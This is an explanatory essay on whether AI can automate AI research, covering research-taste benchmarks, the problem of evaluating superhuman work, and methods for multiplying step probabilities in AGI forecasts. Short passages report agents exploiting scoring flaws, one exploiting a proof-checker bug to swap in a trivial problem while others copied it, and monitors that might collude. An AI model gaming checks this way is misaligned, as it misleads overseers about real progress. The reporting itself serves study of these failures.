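If what is missing is an idea, much depends on whether AI can do the research to find it. That research requires programming and also judgement, which researchers call "research taste": choosing worthwhile problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two of these abilities.

The researchers wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting a trained model, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them. The model being tested only proposed experiments in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code and reported the results. Each attempt had a single Nvidia H100 chip, up to 40 hours of computation and up to 120 hours in total. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits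 and without AI advice. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a result and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

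The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because extra computation usually improves a result only slowly, so a slightly better method can save many hours. Still, the trends suggest that models have mainly become faster at getting good results, and that the results themselves have improved much less.

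Models were also worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from chance. In the strongest human attempts, experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks also provided a fast, accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The human experts had worked with the score available, so the lower figure probably understates how well the model would compare with people who also lacked it.

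Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's account of AI speeding up its own development, says that AI cannot yet design its successor on its own and that this outcome is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues report one of its measurements, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at deciding how to proceed with AI research in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

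### From better experiments to a new paradigm

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods. Every component of those submissions already existed in the research literature, and the same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Most good submissions combined known methods.

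However, the human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a standard recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% changed one of them. A few days with one chip leaves little room for invention, so the result does not show that people have an ability the models lack. The categories may also be too strict. The transformer relied on attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, which all existed already, so a judge might have classed it as a modification. If the missing idea is of that kind, a system that is very good at combining and testing known methods could find it.

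*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a broader study of AI research agents, reports a similar pattern. Reviewers judged only three of 252 solutions to be novel, and those three reframed a particular task without introducing a new technique. Sixteen solutions exploited flaws in the scoring.

Agents do less well on tests that ask them to settle open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and further credit for computing. It did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' human authors rejected both of the papers it wrote, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

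The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Their hypotheses were sensible and close to those of the human researchers, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they had more than half their model budget left at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have since appeared. Still, the search for a new paradigm would depend on these same decisions about how to test ideas and when to change course.

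Choosing a question may be harder for AI than designing a study to answer it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest ones designed better studies than those he had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals that AI models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The benchmark is a poor test of originality, though, because it would give a low score to a brilliant idea that no human published in 2026.

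TasteVal is good evidence that AI can speed up the testing of an idea once somebody has specified the problem and the measure of success. It is weaker evidence that AI can find a new paradigm, because a new paradigm may at first do worse than the old one on every established measure, and a researcher who looks only at the score would drop it. Even so, if Hassabis is right that only one or two big ideas may be missing, people could supply the direction while AI did most of the searching.

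### Experiments that take time

Artificial researchers still have to wait for training runs and new chips, however fast they think. An idea that helps only in very large models would be especially slow to test, and all of TasteVal's experiments ran on one chip.

The best reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments, so running fewer experiments may free up a lot of computing. Doubling the compute multiplier would halve the time needed to reach a result on the same hardware. Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which would let them skip some. This helps most with ideas about software, and would help less with a robot that has to learn from real accidents or with a theory of ageing.

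People disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed, which implies making research labour around 40 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that five times faster would be enough. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which fits the lower figure better, though extra computing power may explain part of the increase.

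Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI's help would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or more computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

return to research effort × extra effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle one, the increase in research effort for each point on the index, must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which its models rose 16 points, which is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is an overestimate, but they expect the figure to rise.

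Jaffe and Sherburn argue that this leaves out better experiments. On their tasks, the compute multiplier doubled for every 4.6 points, so each point was equivalent to about 15% more experimental computation. Adding this effect could make the acceleration self-sustaining, but only if AI directs all experiments and companies stop spending research money on people. If a third of the spending still goes to people, the result depends on uncertain estimates, and acceleration fails once experiments take more than about 30%. These assumptions matter because forecasts such as the AI Futures Model are very sensitive to how quickly research taste improves.

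Progress could also speed up without reaching the missing idea. Suppose a model's cost comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from 100 to 55, and no further improvement to it can take the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could similarly make rapid progress in optimising well-defined parts of its own training while contributing little to a major breakthrough, such as efficient learning in new environments. They add that a narrow system might find such a method while trying to raise a benchmark score, which could turn narrow progress into broad progress.

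### The evaluation problem

All of these routes depend on telling good work from bad. Developers have to know which synthetic answers to keep, a group of copies has to identify which member is right, and an automated researcher has to determine whether its latest idea helped. The evaluation problem is how to give fast, reliable feedback on work beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues warn that without a solution, AI improvement could stall or go wrong.

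Superintelligence may require a way to train AI on work that human experts cannot judge. Human-level AI would not need this breakthrough, though it might need others, such as continual learning or a better world model. Until AI reaches human level, experts can grade its work, though slowly and expensively. Beyond that level, they may no longer understand what they are grading. If a system proposes an economic policy that the best economists cannot follow, training on their ratings rewards whatever convinces them.

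More searching can make this worse. Suppose that of every 1,000 proposals a system makes, one is a real advance and ten are mistakes that the graders cannot distinguish from an advance. Ten of the 11 top-rated proposals are then mistakes, and a system that trains on those 11 learns to make more such mistakes. The agents in *Beyond Final Scores* had a similar problem on a small scale, producing more than five times as many scoring exploits as novel solutions.

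One reply is that the judge does not have to be as capable as the system it judges. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess because the rules determine who won, and a simple program can check a proof it could not have produced. People can also see whether a bridge stands or a drug works without understanding the design. But some outcomes take decades to appear, and others, such as whether a constitution is just, have no agreed test. An AI could become superhuman at mathematics and engineering without this problem being solved, but it would still fall short of DeepMind's standard, which covers virtually everything people do.

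Even automated checkers, such as those used to verify proofs, can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues concluded that AI monitors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human. This is encouraging, but a group of monitors might also be persuaded or collude.

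Researchers have tried several other ways to make evaluation keep up:

- Programs can generate new tests automatically. SuperARC, which Genewein and colleagues describe as an extension of Chollet's puzzles, produces tasks of adjustable complexity and so need not stop at human level. It is still unclear how such tasks could measure general ability, including skills like negotiation.
- Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, breaks a task that is too hard to judge into smaller ones that weaker judges can handle. It works only if the task divides cleanly, and a brilliant strategy may make sense only as a whole.
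- A weaker model can supervise a stronger one as a rehearsal for people supervising superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which AI agents beat human researchers at improving this kind of training, but the agents had an automatic score to aim for.

Developers can also train or prompt AI to judge work that has no checkable answer. Anthropic tested this with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The company estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that a model shares experienced researchers' preferences, which may be wrong about the most original proposals.

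In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found, and they never accepted the agents' weak papers over dozens of revisions. But a reviewer who rejects everything would also have turned those papers down, and the study included no excellent paper to test whether the AI reviewers could recognise one. Testing evaluators on superhuman work is harder still, because the clearest examples come from games and mathematics, where rules or proof checkers already determine whether a result is correct.

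## Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps

Superintelligence may need several advances that nobody has made, such as lasting learning, a better world model and a way to judge superhuman work. To estimate the chance that all of them arrive by a given date, the obvious method is to give each step a probability and multiply. In 2023, two forecasters used this method to estimate a 0.4% chance of a very demanding kind of AGI by 2043. Their critics think the method produces very low probabilities for almost any subject.

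### The chain rule

For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it works for any number of events. Each probability after the first is the probability of that event given that all the earlier ones happened.

Suppose a driver has to cross two bridges over the same river, and floods close each bridge on 20% of days. If the closures were unrelated, the driver could cross both on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of days. But if the same floods always close both, the second bridge is open whenever the first is, so the driver can cross both on 0.8 × 1 = 80% of days.

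Research steps can be linked in the same way. A method that lets models learn from video might also help them form new concepts, and a rise in research spending could bring both advances sooner.

### The ten-step forecast

The forecast of 0.4% comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and that companies have already deployed on a huge scale. A superhuman system that cost $1,000 an hour would not count, so their forecast is compatible with superintelligence well before 2043.

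They list ten steps and give each a probability that assumes the earlier steps succeed. They also apply the same method to 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| Researchers invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
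| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and mass-produce them | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
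| All steps together | 0.4% | 41% |

The 60% for algorithms reflects mixed evidence. Researchers had invented the transformer within a decade of moving neural networks onto graphics chips. But decades of work had not produced software that could replace human drivers or radiologists, or even a simulated 302-neuron worm that could crawl.

The learning step concerns how long an AGI would take to learn complex jobs. People need 20 to 30 years of practice to master them, and much of that practice has to happen in order. An AI chef that improves with each soufflé cannot bake a hundred in a row any faster than a human chef can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected suitable hardware to arrive only shortly before 2043, so an AGI that learned at human speed would not master these jobs by then.

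For the cost step, they estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Matching that on 2023 chips would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Since an AGI might need much more or much less computation than a brain, they considered ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation to 100,000 times as much, and gave each a 10% chance. They gave chips a 50% chance of becoming about ten times as cost-effective and a 40% chance of becoming about a hundred times as cost-effective. A tenfold improvement is enough only at the lowest level, which contributes 0.50 × 0.10 = 5%. A hundredfold improvement is enough at the two lowest levels, which contributes 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%. Less likely cases bring the total to about 16%. Including combinations that cost almost exactly $25 would raise it to about 26%.

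Robots and factories then have to reach an enormous scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that the world might need 40 million new robots a year and between 300,000 and a billion silicon wafers for AI chips. Nvidia was then using about 20,000 wafers a year. The last five steps cover disruptions, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. They assumed that a depression severe enough to slow technology happens once every 200 years, which gives a 10% chance over 20 years, and guessed that half of these depressions would delay AGI past the deadline.

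### Where the 0.4% comes from

The two steps about algorithms and learning multiply to 0.60 × 0.40 = 24%. The other eight, which cover cost, robots, manufacturing and disruption, multiply to 1.7%. Someone certain that researchers would find every missing idea would therefore still get only 1.7%. The forecast is low mostly because of economics and politics, so it is poor evidence that AI lacks crucial ideas.

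The estimate is also of little use for forecasting superintelligence, which would not need to be cheap, have robot bodies or do a large share of the world's work. Without the steps for cost, robots and manufacturing, the remaining probabilities multiply to 9%, although superintelligence might need ideas that transformative AGI does not.

### How the algorithm and cost steps look in 2026

Some of the evidence behind the 60% for algorithms is out of date. Waymo carries passengers without a driver, and language models have solved open problems in mathematics and can finish a week's software work. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were looking for a general method that handles unusual cases in almost any job, and completing long software tasks doesn't show that AI has one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour time horizon refers to what a newcomer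 could do in eight hours, not what an experienced employee who knows the project could do. The tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. With 17 years left, 60% looks too low, but a figure close to 100% would be hard to defend.

The 40% probability for the learning step also looks too low. Developers train one model on the written knowledge of thousands of occupations at once, then let many copies practise in parallel. The soufflé argument still applies to skills that depend on slow feedback from the real world. But a system built in 2030 that could learn like a person would have 13 years to practise before the deadline, so this step is much less of an obstacle if AGI comes early.

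Cost has changed the most, at least for software. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord compared what AI agents cost for work that would take a person an hour, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* At their cheapest, they ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Longer tasks cost more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks so long that it failed half the time.

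Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as agents take on longer tasks, which would make the best results too expensive for ordinary use. He cautions that the OpenAI figures rely on estimated prices and may be several times too high. His method may also overstate the cost near a model's limit, because part of the budget he counts pays for successes on much longer tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that the price of a given level of capability falls rapidly, so a task that is too expensive at first may later become affordable.

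People can still be more cost-effective than AI agents at difficult research. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which humans become more cost-effective. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The best agent was therefore competitive for only about the first 1% of improvement, though companies have since released stronger models.

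Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought that Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, greatly underestimated the computation AGI would need. So far, the evidence has favoured Cotra. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post reviewing the forecast, finds that AI is advancing faster than Cotra predicted and that even 2043 "now feels on the late side" for AGI.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 raises the first three probabilities to 80%, 80% and 70%. The overall forecast rises more than tenfold, but only to 4.7%, because the other seven probabilities haven't changed. How reasonable that is depends on whether the steps are all necessary and whether each probability was estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed.

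### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks forecasters should avoid this method. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

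Yudkowsky's main criticism is that forecasters condition too little on the success of earlier steps. A candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance in the fifth should be higher than first estimated. Even people who know this rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds much less than seeing one.

They also avoid high probabilities. The market price implied something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention. Those figures would have sounded too high, especially to anyone who had read about how common overconfidence is. But a little caution at each step compounds over many steps. If each of ten steps really has a 97% chance, all ten succeed 74% of the time, while a forecaster who cautiously gives each step 85% would estimate 20%.

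The third problem is that forecasters ignore alternative routes and so treat optional steps as required. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the argument, notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had counted as his sixth stage.

One famous miss does not show that the method usually fails. Arbital says Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start, and that his clearer mistake was misjudging what the later odds would be if Trump passed the first four stages.

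### Replies to the charge

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and discuss Silver's forecast. They say they chose steps general enough to cover many routes, without assuming a particular algorithm or design. They also say they conditioned their probabilities properly. In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, but they also expect greater risks of war and regulation, because governments would feel threatened. The same method gives 41% for 2100, so it can produce a high number when there is enough time.

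The 2100 forecast shows that multiplying the probabilities of ten steps does not always give a tiny result, but the 2043 figures could still be wrong. A forecaster could condition too little in both forecasts and notice it only in the one with the tight deadline.

Their treatment of disruptions is a good example of conditioning, since they raised some risks and lowered others. The links between the technical steps are less convincing. In the model in *Agent economics*, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time succeeds at about 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If each attempt at a four-hour task costs $20, the agent needs about 16 attempts per success, which cost $320. If better learning let the agent complete eight-hour tasks half the time, it would succeed at 71% of four-hour tasks, and a success would cost $28. *Agent economics* argues that reliability is by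 far the biggest influence on cost, and that reliability depends on a breakthrough in continual learning. A forecaster who assumes that researchers have solved continual learning should therefore be much more optimistic about cost.

A great success in one step can also make up for a partial failure in another. Very capable AI might do useful work with clumsy robots, and very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for new chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly don't allow for such trade-offs between steps, though within the cost step they let cheaper chips offset a greater need for computation.

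Steven Byrnes defends multiplying the probabilities of several stages. He points out that the chain rule is a theorem, so the multiplication cannot in itself be a fallacy. People go wrong when they treat optional stages as required, or fail to imagine what they would have learned if the earlier stages had succeeded. Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method is therefore too strong.

Jeff Kaufman makes a practical case for multiplying the probabilities of separate steps in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replies that each of his probabilities assumed that nothing had gone wrong earlier. He left out alternative routes because he saw one main route and thought the others much less likely. He thinks listing the steps helps people avoid the planning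 fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and what could go wrong.

He also points to businesses that use the method successfully to predict sales. If 10,000 people visit a shop's website, 8% put something in their basket and 50% of those pay, the shop makes 400 sales. The 50% is already conditional because it counts only people who filled a basket. But the shop can measure both percentages on thousands of earlier customers, and forecasters have no comparable set of past attempts to build AGI.

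### How one success makes others more likely

A simple example shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose superintelligence needs three breakthroughs, and separate teams pursue all three at once. The forecaster doesn't know whether this kind of research is easy or hard, so she considers it equally likely that each breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.02 a year or 0.18 a year, with the same rate for all three. At a constant rate *r*, the chance that a given breakthrough arrives within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

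Over ten years, that chance is 18% at the slow rate and 83% at the fast rate, for an average of 51%. If the forecaster treats the breakthroughs as independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.51³ = 0.13. The correct method is to work out the chance of all three at each rate and then take the average:

(0.18³ + 0.83³) / 2 = 0.29

The chain rule gives the same answer, because each success is evidence for the fast rate:

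| Known successes within the ten years | Chance that the fast rate is correct | Chance of the next breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| None considered yet | 50% | 51% |
| One | 82% | 72% |
| Two | 96% | 81% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 0.29, apart from rounding. Someone who kept using 51% would make Silver's mistake and get less than half the correct answer.

This happens if the breakthroughs all depend on something the forecaster is unsure about, such as how much AI will speed up research, even if none of them causes another. But if each team could start only after the previous one had succeeded, the chance of finishing all three in ten years would fall to 0.14, because the time each step took would add up.

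Links between steps can also lower the probability that all of them succeed. If the teams compete for the same researchers and chips, progress by one may slow the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think success with AGI would make war and regulation more likely, and a forecaster who ignored that would overestimate the combined probability.

### The reverse error

A forecaster can also produce a high number by listing many routes to the same goal. If any one route is enough and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

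1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If each route's true chance is 2%, that figure falls to 18%. People find it hard to assign a probability as low as 2% to an imaginative idea or as high as 97% to a necessary step, so a long list of routes can overstate the overall chance as badly as a long list of steps can understate it.

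Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technological progress to crossing a foggy forest in which boulders block some of the paths. One clear path is enough, so a forecaster cannot rule out a technology by showing that a few paths are blocked. But extra approaches help little if the same problem would defeat them all. For example, notes, long contexts and regular retraining might look like three separate substitutes for continual learning, but all of them could fail if models generalise poorly from experience.

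Suppose any one of the three breakthroughs in the earlier model would be enough. Treating them as independent gives an 88% chance that at least one arrives within ten years, but the correct figure is 72%. If one approach fails for the whole ten years, the slow rate becomes more likely, and the chance that a second approach succeeded in the same period falls from 51% to 29%. Shared causes therefore raise the chance that all the steps succeed and lower the chance that at least one of several routes works.

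### When to split a forecast into steps

Splitting a forecast is most useful when different evidence bears on each step. Chip prices, robot trials and experiments on continual learning are separate subjects, and an expert in one may know little about the others. Splitting also works well when there is one main route and data exist on how often each stage succeeds, as in Kaufman's sales example. A forecaster gains little by estimating ten steps separately if every estimate would come from the same general feeling about AI.

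A few broad steps are usually better than many narrow ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers who think several steps will succeed or fail together should keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. For example, a forecaster who believes that any method good enough to solve continual learning would also make agents cheap could drop one of those two steps.

Before estimating a later step, the forecaster should write down how the earlier ones might have succeeded. One reader of Yudkowsky's post applied this to Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which gave freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would be much better at developing the technology for revival. In AI, an unexpectedly early breakthrough might mean that AI had become good at research,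 which should raise the estimates for the later steps.

The chain rule gives the same joint probability in any order, so forecasters can check their estimates by taking the steps in a different order. Suppose someone gives continual learning a 60% chance, and a good world model a 50% chance if continual learning succeeds. That implies a 30% chance of both. Asked in the other order, the same person gives the world model a 40% chance, and continual learning a 90% chance if the world model succeeds, which implies 36%. The two results should match, so at least one of the four estimates must be wrong.

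A forecaster can also work backwards from a direct estimate of the final outcome. For ten steps to have a 50% chance of all succeeding, each needs a probability of about 93% on average. If 93% seems far too high for the steps on the list, the direct estimate may be too optimistic, but if it seems reasonable, the forecaster may have been too cautious about the individual steps.

### How to check that each step is necessary

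The simplest way to check whether a step is necessary is to try to describe a plausible world in which the final outcome happens without it. For superintelligence, this is easy with robots, since a system could send instructions to human technicians. It is much harder with computer chips, because a completely different kind of hardware would have to be invented and mass-produced first. If the description is plausible, the forecaster should either remove the step or estimate the probability that the other route works if the main one fails. Someone who is unsure whether a step is needed can average over both possibilities.

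Whether a step is necessary depends on the exact outcome being forecast. For example, AI that does nearly all paid work may well need cheap robots. It can also depend on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat learning faster than humans as a necessary step for 2043 but not for 2100.

Each step should also describe a result instead of a favourite method. Before o1, for example, someone might have listed "a new architecture for reasoning", which proved unnecessary. "Reliable reasoning over many steps" would have been a better requirement because it leaves the method open. Similarly, "learns lasting skills on the job" is a safer step than "updates its weights after release", and "predicts the consequences of actions" is safer than "uses JEPA".

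## Estimating from how often breakthroughs have come

A forecaster who thinks AI needs a new idea must estimate the chance of finding it. The obvious evidence is how long people have searched and how often comparable advances have come. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used that evidence to estimate an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Scott Alexander used it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) to argue that an advance as big as the transformer has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Their formulas are similar, so most of the disagreement comes from what they count and when they start counting.

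### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *N* sunrises, the probability of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if she adds two imaginary days to her record, one with a sunrise and one without.

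Davidson first applies this rule to years without AGI, which he defines as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had failed to produce AGI for 64 years. The chance of failing again in the next year is 65/66, then 66/67 in the year after that, and so on. Over 16 years, nearly everything cancels:

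65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this figure is too high because the rule behind it starts out far too optimistic. Applied in 1956, before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and the initial optimism still inflates the estimate after 64 years of failure. The rule is also sensitive to an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

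### Davidson's four inputs

His alternative keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success on the first attempt.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's imaginary sunrise was one virtual success.
- The start date determines how many failures count.
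- The definition of a trial can be a year, an amount of research or an amount of computation.

With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure is

1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2. Davidson's preferred value is 1/300, which gives a 1/364 chance of success on the next trial after 64 failures. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

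The 64 years of failure lower this forecast only slightly. Without them, the chance over 16 years would be 5%. In this model, a very low forecast has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard, rather than from the long history of failed attempts that people often cite as a reason AGI must be far off. If *f* is 1/1000, the forecast is 1.5%, and if it is 1/100, the forecast is 9%.

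Davidson chose *f* by looking at four kinds of comparable event. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, which suggested a range of 1/300 to 1/50. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten other transformative technologies, and a figure much above 1/100 for each would imply implausibly many successes per decade. A notable mathematical conjecture had roughly a 1/170 chance of being settled in a given year. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

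The number of virtual successes is less important. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1% yearly chance of success and then sees 100 years of failure. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 0.5%. With ten, it falls only to 0.9%, and with 0.1, it falls to 0.09%. Davidson finds the drops to 0.9% and 0.09% unreasonable and prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

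This calculation gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. To correct for that, Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field with typical growth, 4.3% a year, would get the same forecast as before. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each year contains roughly 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 typical years, and the next 16 as about 40. With *f* still at 1/300, the forecast for 2036 doubles to 8%.

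The forecast rises further when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the computation used in the largest training run so far. It is about 7% if the most expensive run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if that run costs $100 billion. Other assumptions, including much later start dates, bring Davidson's central estimate for this version to 15%.

To reach his overall figure of 8%, he starts by giving each of the three versions a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can never be built a weight of 10%. He then shifts weight away from the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI before 2020. More sceptical inputs give 1% and more optimistic ones 18%. The probability rises slowly after 2036, to about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022).

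Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. His model depends only on whether AGI exists and how much effort has gone into it, so it leaves out the progress of language models in the intervening years, from writing passable news stories to settling famous open problems. Davidson acknowledges this limit and offers his result as a starting point, to be adjusted for everything known about actual AI systems. By late 2026 that adjustment matters far more than the starting point. One of his inputs is also out of date. He cautiously assumed a $100 million training run for 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

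### When AGI needs several things

Davidson extends the model to the case where AGI requires several independent goals, each with its own first-trial probability. Suppose there are two goals and *f* is 1/100 for each. This keeps the chance of AGI in the first century of research at 25%, the same as for a single goal with *f* at 1/300. The chance of reaching a given goal within *n* years is *n*/(*n* + 99), which is 39% after 64 years and 45% after 80. The chance of having reached both is therefore 15% by 2020 and 20% by 2036. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is

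(0.200 − 0.154) / (1 − 0.154) = 5.4%

Adding a second requirement raises the forecast from 4% to 5.4%. Two requirements make success in the early decades very unlikely, so if the chance for the whole century stays the same, more of it must fall in later decades. The calculation also allows for the possibility that researchers had already reached one of the goals by 2020 and needed only the other.

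For someone who believes that both goals were still unmet, each has a 16/179, or 9%, chance of being met by 2036, and the chance of both is 0.8%. Most sceptics about superintelligence are in this position, because they name particular abilities that they think AI still lacks. Davidson deliberately avoids such judgements. His version also treats the goals as independent, so the 0.8% is too low if the same research improvement would help with both.

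### Alexander's argument from Lindy's law

Alexander responds to the argument that language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far away to worry about. He grants the first two claims for the sake of argument and disputes the third. He lists six landmark discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning at the time of use in 2024.

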